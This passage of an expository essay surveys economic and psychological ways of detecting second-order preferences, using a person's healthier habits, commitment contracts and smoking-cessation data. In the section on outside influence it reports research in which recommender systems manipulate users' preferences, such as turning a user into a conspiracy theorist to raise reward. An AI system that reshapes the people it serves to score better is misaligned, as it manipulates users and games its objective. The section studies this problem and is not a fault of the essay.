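purchases. For a £5 bottle of wine, a search that costs £10 of her time and a price that worsens by 1 per cent per purchase, r is 20. For nineteen purchases out of twenty, then, she does what she did last time, and that is the sensible thing to do. It also follows that she may respond late to a change in price.

This is still a kind of calculation, but other accounts give a larger role to cues, such as the sight of a familiar bar. *A Theory of Natural Addiction* (Smith and Tasnádi, 2005) reviews biomedical research on how opiates act in the brains of mammals, and concludes that it supports the importance of cues, attention and self-control in addiction. Opiates are an extreme case, so going to bed late may not work in the same way.

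Suppose Ruth used to spend her evenings in a bar, where she drank, smoked and stayed until midnight. When the bar closes down, she stops doing all three. Her diet and screen use stay the same because those are habits she has at home. If a colleague at her new office also takes her running at lunchtime, the neighbour can explain the whole pattern without supposing that Ruth decided to change anything.

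On this explanation, habits change together because they share a setting. A second-order preference for being healthy would instead change habits that share a purpose, wherever they take place. The neighbour could ask whether Ruth has changed any habits unconnected with the bar or the office, and whether she smokes when she visits a bar in another town. The neighbour could also look at what Ruth does after a routine is interrupted. If the colleague leaves and Ruth stops running, the cue probably mattered more than any wish of hers. But a person who wants to become a runner may arrange to run with a colleague so that she no longer has to think about it, and after a year her running could be as automatic as anyone else's.

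### A change in what matters to her

A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. A workaholic falls ill and rearranges her priorities. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, doubt that what such people learn from the experience fully explains the change. The businessman already knew that life was short and that other people were poor. Dietrich and List suggest that he began to be motivated by features of his options that he had known about all along.

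In their model, each option has a position on several dimensions, such as pleasure, health and cost. At any time only some of these dimensions are "motivationally salient", meaning that they help to shape the person's preferences. The model has two main conditions:

- If two options are the same on every salient dimension, the person is indifferent between them.
- If her preference between two options changes when a new dimension becomes salient, the options must differ on that dimension. (The official condition is slightly weaker.)

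Dietrich and List prove that, when at least three dimensions can make a difference, these conditions hold exactly if the person's preferences follow the sum

u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), taken over the dimensions j in S

S is now the set of salient dimensions, and v_j(x_j) is the value she attaches to option x's position on dimension j. The values never change, but the set of dimensions she sums them over does.

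The model can reproduce Ruth's year exactly. The table below uses invented numbers to compare each of her old habits with a healthier alternative that scores zero on both dimensions.

| Old habit | Pleasure | Health | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | +4 | −9 | −5 |
| Drinking most evenings | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Going to bed late | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Not exercising | +3 | −6 | −3 |
| Eating badly | +6 | −4 | +2 |
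| Evenings in front of a screen | +5 | −2 | +3 |

While only pleasure is salient, Ruth keeps all six habits. Once health becomes salient too, she gives up four and keeps two. This change in salience explains her behaviour without requiring her to think about her own preferences. The explanation is perhaps the most serious alternative to the neighbour's bolder conclusion, because the same change also accounts for the two habits she kept.

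If health became salient to Ruth on one day in January, all four preferences should have changed then, whereas someone trying to change herself might tackle one habit at a time. If salience explains the change, the new preferences should also feel like Ruth's own, so that apart from withdrawal symptoms she has little to struggle against. Dimensions can later lose their salience. Dietrich and List give the example of a poor person who grows rich and stops caring about the features of options that relate to poverty, though she remembers everything she knew about being poor. If a fright made health salient to Ruth, her old habits could return as the fright wears off.

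Dietrich and List deliberately leave open why a dimension becomes salient. The cause might be an illness or a new friend, but it might also be something Ruth did herself. If she wished she cared more about her health and stuck a photograph of a diseased lung to the fridge, a second-order preference would have caused the change in salience. Their model describes how her preferences changed, but the neighbour would still have to find out what made the dimension salient.

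How much the explanation rules out also depends on how an observer identifies the salient dimensions. Dietrich and List allow two readings of salience. If it is a psychological fact about how Ruth sees her options, the neighbour could in principle test it separately, for example by finding out what she notices on a menu. If the salient dimensions are just whichever ones make the two conditions hold, he can choose them afterwards to fit almost any change.

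### Influence from outside

Other people may have changed Ruth's behaviour for their own reasons. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith held that advertisers create new desires. Stigler and Becker disagreed, and argued that advertising changes what consumers believe they are getting for their money. Suppose Ruth thinks a £100 pair of running shoes will give her one unit of fitness, and an advertisement persuades her, rightly or wrongly, that they will give her 1.25. The shadow price of a unit of fitness falls from £100 to £80, and she buys the shoes even though her taste for fitness hasn't changed.

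Stigler and Becker explained fashion in a similar way. People want social distinction, and when others gain it by taking up something new, those who don't take it up fall behind. If everyone in Ruth's circle has started running and stopped smoking, she may do the same to keep her place. They add that fashion concentrates on things other people can see. Ruth's friends can see that she runs and doesn't smoke, but they mostly can't see when she goes to bed. If the neighbour finds that she has also changed habits her friends wouldn't notice, fashion is less likely to be the reason. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker 1996) later treated social influences more generally as a kind of capital. A person's past experiences form her "personal" capital and the influence of others forms her "social" capital, and both affect what she chooses.

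Recommender systems, which choose what an online platform shows each user, can influence users' preferences while learning them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that when a user's behaviour changes, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned about her or changed her. A system can also predict its users better by making them more predictable. If Ruth watched a few videos about running and the platform then showed her hundreds, she may have become a runner partly because of the recommendations.

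*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system can come to influence people in this way. In its example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. His reaction to the first conspiracy video scores −100, but the video changes his preferences, and his reaction to each later one scores +100. A system that maximises the total score over more than two steps will always choose to change him. Bob ends up satisfied with what he sees, but his satisfaction is not evidence that he ever wanted to become a conspiracy theorist.

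One proposed remedy is to penalise a system for shifting preferences in ways that random recommendations would not have. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome the shift. For example, a stream of running videos might turn two people into runners. One is delighted because she had wanted for years to enjoy exercise, while the other resents the hours he now spends on it. The system influenced both in the same way, so knowing what caused the changes would not distinguish the two cases. Ashton and Franklin argue that one has to know people's second-order preferences to tell welcome influence from unwelcome. They add that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, and may accept persuasion by a friend but not by an advertiser.

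This makes second-order preferences useful even if they caused nothing. If the platform was entirely responsible for Ruth's running, it would still matter whether she had wanted to enjoy exercise, but only if she had wanted this before she saw the videos. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system might also set out to change users' second-order preferences, and so make its other effects on them look legitimate.

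### Behaviour first and approval afterwards

Approval might also come from Ruth's own behaviour. According to one psychological theory, people whose preferences are vague infer them from what they remember doing, much as they infer a stranger's preferences by watching him. Ruth notices that she has been running for two months and concludes that she must like it. According to another theory, people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when they have chosen something with drawbacks over something with advantages, and they reduce it by raising their opinion of what they chose. If either theory is right, Ruth might have started each new habit for a trivial reason and only later come to approve of them all.

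For decades, psychologists tested such theories by asking people to rate some objects, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. The chosen object's rating usually rose. However, this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. A first rating is imprecise, so a person may give two paintings the same score while liking one slightly more. She then chooses that one, and is likely to rate it higher the second time because she already liked it more. Later researchers avoided the problem by tricking participants about what they had chosen, but the choices in those studies were hypothetical.

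Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, designed a test with real money and no deception. In the first stage, each online participant made eight choices between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. One target, for example, gave a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Its alternative might offer the same prizes, with the chance of the larger one five percentage points higher or lower. The researchers randomly assigned participants to better or worse alternatives, which let them control who chose the targets and who rejected them. The choices therefore revealed nothing about participants' tastes except that they preferred more money to less.

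In the second stage, participants chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse, such as a 38 per cent chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. If choosing something makes people like it more, participants who had chosen the targets earlier should have chosen them more often in this stage than those who had not.

People who had chosen the target lotteries before were not detectably more likely to choose them later than people who had rejected them. The researchers recruited 840 people, 120 of them for a separate baseline group. After excluding participants who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once, they compared 298 people who had chosen the targets with 288 who had rejected them. Those who had chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them did so 6.02 times, a difference that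 chance could easily produce (p = 0.37). The baseline group, who had not seen the targets before, averaged 6.06. The more difficult choices showed no sign of an effect either.

The study is strong evidence against a large effect of this kind on choices between lotteries. It is a little weaker than planned, because it ended up with 586 participants and the researchers had calculated that they needed 650 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. However, including the people they had excluded did not change the result.

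The experiment is much less informative about Ruth. It took under seven minutes, the choices in its first stage involved no sacrifice, and hardly anyone takes pride in choosing a particular lottery. Ruth gave up things she enjoyed and kept it up for months, in matters that people take pride in. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that choices involving a trade-off might have effects that their design could not detect. They were also testing whether choosing something makes people prefer it, which would be a change in a first-order preference. They did not test whether people come to approve of the preferences they already act on. Ruth's approval may therefore still have come second, although this experiment gives no support for that.

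### Signs that separate the explanations

The table lists what an observer should expect to see under each explanation. The entries are tendencies, and several are based on the reasoning above rather than on direct tests.

| Explanation | Timing | Effort | Response to price | Spread across habits | After a disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, income or beliefs | Soon after the price change or the news | Little, apart from withdrawal | Strong, and reverses if the price does | Habits that the price or the news affects | New habit resumes if the reason still holds |
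| Stock of past consumption | Gradual, or a sudden stop at a threshold | High at first, then falls | Starts before an announced rise and grows over time | One habit at a time, unless they share a cause | Depends on how far the stock has changed |
| Habit without deliberation | After a change of setting | Little | Late or weak | Habits that share a setting | Resumes only if the cues return |
| Change in what is salient | After some experience, with no earlier wish needed | Little, apart from withdrawal | Depends on whether cost is salient | Habits that differ on the new dimension | Resumes while that dimension stays salient |
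| Influence from outside | After exposure | Little | Depends on what the influence changed | Advertised, recommended or visible habits | Fades if the exposure ends |
| Behaviour first, approval later | Approval follows the habit | Little struggle beforehand | None in particular | Any habit she happens to start | More likely to resume once she approves |
| Second-order preference | The wish comes first | Often high, since she opposes a preference she still has | Change can occur at constant prices | Habits that fall under the wish, in any setting | She tries to start again |

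Timing is the best evidence against the explanation that the running caused the approval, because approval that came first cannot be a result of the running. An announced tax rise separates a smoker who plans ahead from one who acts out of habit, since only the planner has a reason to cut down before the tax takes effect. Prices help less in identifying a second-order preference, because a smoker who wishes to be free of her craving may well wait to quit until a month when cigarettes are expensive.

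The neighbour's main evidence is the spread of Ruth's new habits. It counts against a closed bar, a single advertisement or a separate stock for each habit, because the changes involve different goods and probably different places. But it does little to distinguish a second-order preference from a medical diagnosis, greater patience or health becoming more salient, each of which would also favour several healthy habits at once. This weakens the earlier claim that her changes are more common among people with such a preference, since many people without it will have one of these other reasons.

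He would learn more from a disruption. Suppose Ruth breaks an ankle in February and cannot run for ten weeks. If she ran only because of her colleague or her video feed, she may never start again. If she ran because of a diagnosis or because health had become salient, she should resume as long as she still believes the diagnosis or is still motivated by health. He would learn the most if she recovered and found that she no longer cared much about being fit. If caring about fitness was her only reason to run, she would now have none, but if she also wanted to care about it, she would still have a reason, and she might sign up for a race in the hope that training would bring back her old enthusiasm.

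## Failed attempts, commitments and self-reports

So far, Ruth's neighbour has considered only the changes Ruth completed. People who want different preferences often fail to acquire them, and these failures can also be informative. Ruth might have thrown away her cigarettes in March and bought more in April. She might have paid for a gym contract that fined her for staying at home, or told a friend that she was sick of wanting a drink every evening.

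### Smokers who try and fail

In 2022, 67.7 per cent of American adults who smoked wanted to quit, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024). In 2024, 54.9 per cent of adult smokers either stopped for at least a day while trying to quit or quit altogether, according to the US government's Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP). ODPHP's *Increase successful quit attempts in adults who smoke* puts that year's success rate at 11.4 per cent, counting as successes only people who had last smoked between six months and a year before their interview. The comparison with 2022 is rough because only the 2024 figures are adjusted for age.

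The success rate is a poor guide to how many smokers want to quit. It rose by about a third, from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 11.4 per cent in 2024, while the share who tried hardly changed. The share who wanted to quit seems to have been stable for longer, since an earlier government report, *Quitting Smoking Among Adults*, gives 68.0 per cent for 2015. Similarly, VanFrank and colleagues found that menthol smokers were more likely than other smokers to want to quit (72.2 against 65.4 per cent) and to try (57.3 against 50.4 per cent), but not detectably more likely to succeed. One possible reason is that fewer of them used counselling or medication.

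Many failures are also temporary. About two in three American adults who ever smoked have since quit. The CDC, the US public health agency, put the share at 66.5 per cent in 2021, and the American Cancer Society's *Smoking Cessation* puts it at 65 per cent in 2024, presumably using a slightly different count.

A failed attempt can be better evidence of a second-order preference than a success. In the earlier illustration, 10 per cent of smokers who wish to be free of their craving quit in a given year, compared with 4 per cent of those without the wish. Suppose that 45 per cent of the first group try and fail, compared with 16 per cent of the second. A smoker with the wish is then 2.8 times as likely as one without it to try and fail, but only 2.5 times as likely to quit. An observer who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a smoker had the wish should raise that to about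 74 per cent after one year with a failed attempt, and to about 96 per cent after three such years if the years are independent.

These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect similar ones. A smoker who loses her taste for tobacco will usually manage to quit. One who keeps trying and failing still has the craving and also has some motive that opposes it. If a smoker has tried to quit nine times, it is much harder to share Hirschman's doubt that people in permanent conflict really have the second-order preferences they profess.

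However, the opposing motive need not be a second-order preference. A woman whose insurer charges smokers more may try to quit every January to save money, without caring what she craves. If the insurer drops the surcharge and she stops trying, money was probably her only motive. Attempts that continue as outside reasons come and go are better evidence of a second-order preference, although they could also come from a lasting first-order concern for her health.

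### Resolutions and precommitment

A smoker can also make and abandon the same resolution every week because of the way she weighs the future. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained how. In his model, a person at time τ ranks her possible plans for consumption C by

Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction she gets at time t, and λ is the weight she gives it based on how far away t is. The weight of a given Saturday therefore changes as it gets closer. Strotz showed that she will keep confirming her original plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ, meaning each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

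Suppose a smoker is thinking on Thursday about a party on Saturday. Smoking a cigarette at the party would be worth 3 to her on Saturday, and waking up without having smoked would be worth 5 to her on Sunday. She divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. On Thursday the cigarette is worth 3/3 = 1 and the smoke-free morning 5/4 = 1.25, so she resolves to abstain. On Saturday the cigarette is worth 3 and the smoke-free morning 5/2 = 2.5, so she smokes. If she instead halved the value for each day of delay, she would prefer the cigarette on both days and never resolve to abstain.

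Strotz mentions people who decide to quit smoking or drinking "after the week-end". Someone who doesn't foresee her own change of plan could keep postponing indefinitely. If she does foresee it, she can precommit, by removing a future option or arranging a penalty for choosing it, or she can settle for the best plan that she will actually follow. Strotz's examples of precommitment include Christmas Clubs, savings plans that people join despite low returns, and his own decision to spread his nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have used the interest he gave up.

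None of this requires a second-order preference. On Thursday the smoker wants not to smoke on Saturday, which is a preference about smoking. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers, each of whom controls the family estate for a year and may want to restrict what the next can do with it. The eldest can want his brothers to spend the money wisely without caring what they would like to spend it on.

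Precommitment can still help an observer tell whether a person has lost an old preference or only learned to control it. Strotz thought that upbringing changes some people's tastes so thoroughly that they discount the future consistently, and under his assumptions precommitment never appeals to them. He thought it teaches others to behave consistently without changing their original tastes, and that these people have occasional "splurges, binges, and extravagances". If Ruth refuses to keep wine in the house even after a year of hardly drinking, she probably still has some of her old preference for it.

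Her neighbour should infer much less if she takes no such precautions. Strotz believed that people would bind themselves more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and that this uncertainty also makes them willing to pay to keep options open.

### Paying to remove the burger

In Strotz's model, commitment is useful because a person's preferences will change. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) showed that someone whose preferences stay the same may also want to commit. In their example, a woman decides in the morning what to have for lunch. She prefers a healthy vegetarian dish, but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and resist the burger.

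Her morning choice is between menus. Gul and Pesendorfer give the value of a menu A as

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The function u ranks lunches when she can commit to one of them, and v measures how tempting each one is. At lunchtime she picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the one she picks.

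Suppose the vegetarian dish is a salad with u = 4 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 1 and v = 2. If the menu has both, the salad scores 4 + 0 = 4 and the burger 1 + 2 = 3, so she eats the salad. But the burger's temptation still lowers the total by 2, from 4 to 2.

| Menu | What she eats | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 0 | 4 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 2 | 2 |
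| Burger only | Burger | 0 | 1 |

She would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the burger taken off the menu, even though she wouldn't eat it. Someone who watched only what she ate would see salad at both restaurants and learn nothing about the conflict. The evidence is her choice of the vegetarian restaurant, particularly if it is more expensive or further away.

If the burger's temptation were 4, she would give in, and the mixed menu would be worth 5 − 4 = 1, the same as the burger alone. In Strotz's model, the two menus are also worth the same to someone who foresees that she will eat the burger. Strictly preferring the mixed menu to the burger alone is therefore a sign of self-control. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer later worked out which patterns of choice identify Strotz's model.

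The formula depends on an assumption called Set Betweenness: if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then she likes the two menus combined no more than A and no less than B. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation may not work like this. A dieter might resist a burger or a cake alone but be worn down by having both in front of her, and so rank the combined menu below either of the smaller ones. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the assumption excludes forms of temptation that may matter in applications, and propose two weaker conditions. The formula also assumes that in the morning she knows exactly how strong the craving will be and how hard it will be to resist. Many people don't, so what they pay to avoid a temptation may be a poor measure of how much it would trouble them.

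Choosing the vegetarian restaurant may not reveal a second-order preference. Both u and v rank lunches, and nothing in the formula ranks her preferences among lunches. She may dislike sitting next to a burger she is trying not to eat, just as she might dislike a noisy table.

Offering her a drug that removed the craving wouldn't show whether she has a second-order preference either. If v were zero for both dishes, the mixed menu would be worth 4, so the drug would be worth 2 to her, the same as removing the burger from the menu. The formula therefore implies that she would pay to change a preference even though she cares only about having a pleasant lunch, so a second-order preference might not be needed to explain her choice.

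Her choice about the drug would be more informative if she could always go to the vegetarian restaurant free of charge. According to the formula, the drug would then add nothing, because the salad-only menu is already worth 4. If she still wanted the drug, she would have some further reason. She might not want to be a person who craves burgers, or she might find the craving unpleasant wherever she eats, though that would be a first-order reason. Conversely, a food critic might want the commitment without the change of preference. She might book the vegetarian restaurant for the sake of her heart but refuse the drug because she values her love of burgers.

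### Commitment contracts in the field

Economists have offered people commitments outside the laboratory. Dean's lecture slides, *Temptation and Self Control* (2022), list a 2006 study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin among the field's influential papers. The study examined a commitment savings product in the Philippines. Such products typically lock a saver's money away until a date she has chosen or until she has saved an amount she has chosen. If the bank pays no extra interest, someone who trusts her future self has no obvious reason to sign up. A smoker could make a similar commitment by handing over a deposit that she would lose if a test found nicotine.

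Someone who accepts a commitment contract may not want to change her behaviour. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym. The researchers offered contracts that would penalise members for not going often enough, with no chance of a financial gain. Many members accepted, and the contracts significantly increased how much they exercised. But the researchers also offered contracts that would penalise members for going too often, and the working-paper version reports that about half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often.

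A settled wish to exercise more can't explain both choices. Some members may have misunderstood the offer, struggled to work out what a contract was worth to them, or agreed because somebody asked. The other half probably includes some mistakes too, because a person who accepts offers more or less at random will sometimes accept only the one that fits the researchers' theory.

Two other results support this reading. Whether members took a contract had little to do with how inconsistent they were over time or believed themselves to be. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, but it should have risen if people took contracts because they understood their own weakness. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would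 have produced the same average change in behaviour more efficiently.

The payments also allow a better measure than a yes-or-no offer. Suppose a member would receive £1 per visit, expects to make ten visits, and would give up £12 to have this incentive. She expects to earn only £10 from it, so she must value its effect on her behaviour at £2 or more. Using members' valuations and expectations, the researchers found that members did on average value changing their behaviour. Many therefore seem to have wanted to exercise more, even though signing a contract did not reliably show which ones did. None of these measures distinguishes wanting to go to the gym more often from wanting to be someone who likes going.

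### A model of preferences over preferences

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, puts second-order preferences into the model directly. For Ji, to prefer "preferring x to y" is to prefer acting as if one had that preference. Someone with this attitude thinks it better to give up y willingly for x than to give up x for y. The thing she evaluates is therefore an act of choosing, which consists of an option x and the menu A from which she picks it. Its value is

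V(x, A) = w(x) − w(r(A))

The function w ranks options as she thinks she ideally should, and r(A) is a reference option that she compares her choice with. (Ji uses v for the ideal ranking, but here it is w because Gul and Pesendorfer use v for temptation.) If a menu has only one option, her choice has a value of zero, because taking the only available option doesn't reveal her preferences. A positive value corresponds to pride and a negative one to guilt.

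The reference can depend on what she expects of herself. Ji's example is an alcoholic who takes no pride in choosing filtered water over tap water, since his addiction never inclined him towards the tap water. Choosing coffee when wine is available is an achievement. If e ranks the options as she expects to want them, the value of the reference in this version of the model is

w(r(A)) = max over A of (w + e) − max over A of e

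Ji applies this to a dictator game, in which one person divides money between himself and a passive recipient. Suppose the dictator expects himself to care only about his own money but thinks he should care only about the recipient's. He can choose a fair division of 5 each, or a selfish one that gives him 6 and the recipient 4. The reference is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the fair choice is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If he can also choose a division of 7 each, the reference rises to 14 − 7 = 7, and choosing that division is worth 7 − 7 = 0. Both players are richer, but the dictator has nothing to be proud of, because he didn't have to choose between money and fairness.

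Second-order preferences are hard to observe because people nearly always care about outcomes as well. Ji proposes three tests:

- **Choosing a menu.** Before the game, the dictator privately decides which divisions will be available to him. If he removes the one that gives both players 7, he gives up money for the chance to act fairly. According to Ji, existing models of temptation can't explain this, because the division he removes is both the most tempting and the best.
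- **Combining choices with reports.** Participants choose from menus that a computer has assigned, then report how proud or guilty each possible choice would make them feel. Researchers use both kinds of data to estimate whether the dictator is better off with the smaller menu.
- **Choosing a dictator.** A recipient who cares only about money picks his dictator from several candidates after seeing what each of them chose in an earlier game. He should prefer a candidate who chose the fair division over the selfish one, and should learn nothing from a candidate who had only one option.

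Ji proposes these tests but reports no data from them. Ji points out that in the first test, a dictator who discards the division of 7 each may feel responsible for making both players poorer, so he might keep it even if he would have been prouder with the smaller menu. The second test avoids this problem because the dictator doesn't choose the menu, but it relies on what people say about their feelings.

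The third test produces the cleanest data on how one person ranks another's preferences. But the recipient ranks the dictators' preferences to get more money for himself, much as a parent might pick a babysitter who likes children. The test shows whether people's rankings of preferences have the structure that Ji assumes, but not that anyone cares which preferences he himself has.

Ji's model also shows how commitments can be misread. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is a special case of the model, and the term they interpret as temptation can instead represent an ideal. Suppose a man sees a charity collector ahead. He would rather keep his money (4) than give it away (1), but thinks that ideally he would prefer giving (2) to keeping (0). These are the same numbers as in the salad and burger example. If he meets the collector, he keeps his money but feels guilty, which reduces the value of the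 encounter to 2, so he crosses the street to get 4 instead. Unlike the woman, who avoids the burger because she might want it, he avoids the collector because he thinks he should want to give. An observer who took every commitment as a sign of what a person would like to prefer would wrongly conclude that he would like to prefer keeping his money.

The model covers only some of what people mean by wanting different preferences. In one of Ji's examples, Amy finds that the dishes are dirty. She may be upset that they are dirty, that her husband deliberately left them, or that he would dislike washing them even if he did it willingly. Ji's second-order preferences concern what the husband chooses to do, and Ji sets aside preferences about the husband's desires. The model can therefore represent a smoker who would be proud to turn down a cigarette, but not her wish that she didn't crave one.

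### Asking people

The simplest way to find out about that wish is to ask the person. Her own account, particularly in an old diary or letter, can also provide evidence about timing that a record of her choices often lacks.

The quitting surveys ask smokers whether they want to stop, which is an action, so the 67.7 per cent who said yes do not necessarily wish they had no craving. VanFrank and colleagues also warn that people may have given the answer they thought respectable or misremembered what they did. Among smokers aged 18 to 24, 56.5 per cent wanted to quit, yet 74.4 per cent of that age group had tried or succeeded in the past year. The two questions cover different periods, and the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be much smaller. Some of these smokers may also have tried, failed and stopped wanting to quit before the interview.

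A more basic worry is that a self-report may express a belief about what is good rather than a second-order preference. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want to smoke" might mean only that smoking is bad for people, or that a sensible person would disapprove of it. Finding out whether smoking is in fact bad for her would establish whether the second-order preference is a good one to have, but not whether she has it.

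An interviewer could learn more by asking more specific questions, such as whether she would still want to lose the craving if cigarettes turned out to be harmless, or whether she would take a drug that removed it even if the drug caused a week of nausea. If she says that smoking is bad but has no interest in the drug even when it is free and safe, her first answer was probably a judgement about smoking. Her answers to hypothetical questions could be wrong too, but they are less likely to be consistent if she is only repeating what she thinks is respectable.

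Some psychologists have tried to explain why first-order and second-order preferences can conflict. They propose that first-order preferences are reflexive, meaning that people act on them without deliberation, and that second-order preferences come from reflection on one's values and beliefs. Reflexive preferences can include habits as well as bodily cravings. For example, a workaholic may once have thought carefully about the value of hard work, but now works through every weekend out of habit. On this account, self-control means acting on the reflective preference when the two conflict, although the psychologists allow that someone may be better off following the reflexive one.

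The proposal suggests looking for second-order preferences in people's considered answers. However, it is a framework with questions left for future research. A smoker who thinks hard before answering may still be thinking about cigarettes rather than about her desire for them. A second-order preference can also be immediate, as when someone feels a flash of jealousy and at once wishes she didn't.

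### How observers read a series of choices

If Ruth's neighbour can't ask her, he has to interpret what he sees. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied how people do this. They were designing an algorithm to learn preferences from behaviour, and worried about cases like a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A program might accurately predict when she will next smoke and still misidentify what she values.

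Their algorithm allows for false beliefs, random error and discounting of the future like the smoker's before the party. It models this discounting by dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means steeper discounting. The researchers tested the algorithm on simple maps of a person walking to lunch past a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. On one map, the person takes the shortest route towards the cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. On another, the person takes a longer route that avoids that shop and eats at the cafe. Someone who foresaw the temptation would have a reason to make this detour.

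In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the same person choose lunch three times. He went to the doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the cafe once. Although he chose doughnuts more often, 54 per cent of the participants said that he preferred the cafe, and the algorithm gave this a probability of 59 per cent. That probability rose when the researchers set the algorithm to assume less random error, because the detour was then less likely to be a mistake. A version of the algorithm that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that he preferred doughnuts.

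The human result of 54 per cent represents 27 of 50 people. Evans and colleagues give a margin of plus or minus 7 percentage points and call it a 95 per cent interval, but with 50 participants 7 points is about one standard error. The 95 per cent interval is roughly twice as wide, from 40 to 68 per cent. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that most people would infer a preference for the cafe, and random guessing would have produced a similar split. It does count against the idea that nearly everybody judges preference by the number of visits.

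In one of the other two experiments, 120 participants learned that the person knew the area, and had already seen him go to the cafe twice by an efficient route. They rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. In the other, participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. More of them suggested that the person had a false belief, such as thinking that the noodle shop was open, or that he simply preferred one place to another. Evans and colleagues point out that the temptation explanation works only if his liking for the cafe and his impatience are in a narrow range.

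Even the participants who recognised a detour around temptation may not have been attributing a second-order preference. The person in the algorithm has a single set of values and discounts them impatiently, but has no view about either the values or the discounting. If the neighbour notices that Ruth now walks home the long way, avoiding the street with the off-licence, he might think she enjoys the walk, believes the shorter road is closed, or doesn't trust herself near the wine. Knowing that she had tried to stop drinking twice before would make the last explanation much more likely. To find out whether she also wishes the wine didn't tempt her, he would probably have to ask.

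## A formal test for second-order preferences in choice data

Ruth's neighbour has seen only a few of her choices, but suppose he had a complete record of what she would choose on any occasion in each of several years. *Revealed deliberate preference change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2023) gives conditions under which a person's preferences change as if she were selecting them according to a fixed second-order preference, which it calls a meta-preference. If Ruth's choices break these conditions, no second-order preference of the kind it describes can explain the changes.

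The 2020 draft of *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze) presents the easiest version of the model to follow, in which an option either has or lacks each attribute. A 2022 revision renames some of the conditions and strengthens one.

### Attributes, awareness and reachable preferences

In the model, each option is a set of attributes. Suppose that an evening can be pleasant (p), healthy (h), sociable (s) or any combination of these. That gives seven kinds of evening:

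| Attributes | Example |
|---|---|
| {p} | Television |
| {h} | A run alone in the rain |
| {s} | Dinner with dull relatives |
| {p, h} | A swim |
| {p, s} | The pub |
| {h, s} | A running club in winter |
| {p, h, s} | A dance class |

At any time, only some attributes are relevant to a person's choices. Let M be the set of relevant attributes. If M = {p} and she likes pleasant evenings, she is indifferent between television, the swim, the pub and the dance class, and prefers all four to the other three evenings. If M = {h}, she sorts the same evenings into healthy and unhealthy ones. In general, she likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when

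x ∩ M ≥ y ∩ M

Here x ∩ M contains the attributes of x that she takes into account, and ≥ is her "attribute ordering", which ranks sets of attributes and never changes. Unlike the sum in Dietrich and List's model of salience, this ordering allows the value of one attribute to depend on the others. For example, she may enjoy company at the pub but dislike it on a run.

Her first-order preferences change when M changes. Between one period and the next, she becomes aware of a set of attributes A, perhaps through a conversation, a news story or her own reflection. She can add any attribute in A to M, or remove it, but has to leave the others as they are. She can therefore reach every set M′ for which

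M \ A ⊆ M′ ⊆ M ∪ A

where M \ A is M without the attributes in A. If M = {p} and A = {h}, she can keep {p} or move to {p, h}. If A = {p, h}, she can also move to {h}, or to the empty set, which would leave her indifferent between all seven evenings.

The decision-maker moves to whichever reachable set of attributes is highest in her second-order preference, a fixed ranking ▷ of all the sets she might treat as relevant. Each set produces a first-order preference, so ranking the sets also ranks her possible first-order preferences. Only her awareness limits which sets she can reach, so if she were aware of every attribute from the start, she would move straight to her highest-ranked set and stay there.

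An observer knows the attributes of every option. For each period t and menu K, he sees C_t(K), the set of all options in K that the decision-maker would be content to choose. This lets him distinguish a tie from a strict preference. He has to infer M, A, the attribute ordering and the second-order preference.

The model assumes the timing, direction and causation needed to attribute a second-order preference. The observer can test only whether the person's choices are consistent with these assumptions.

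### The conditions on her choices

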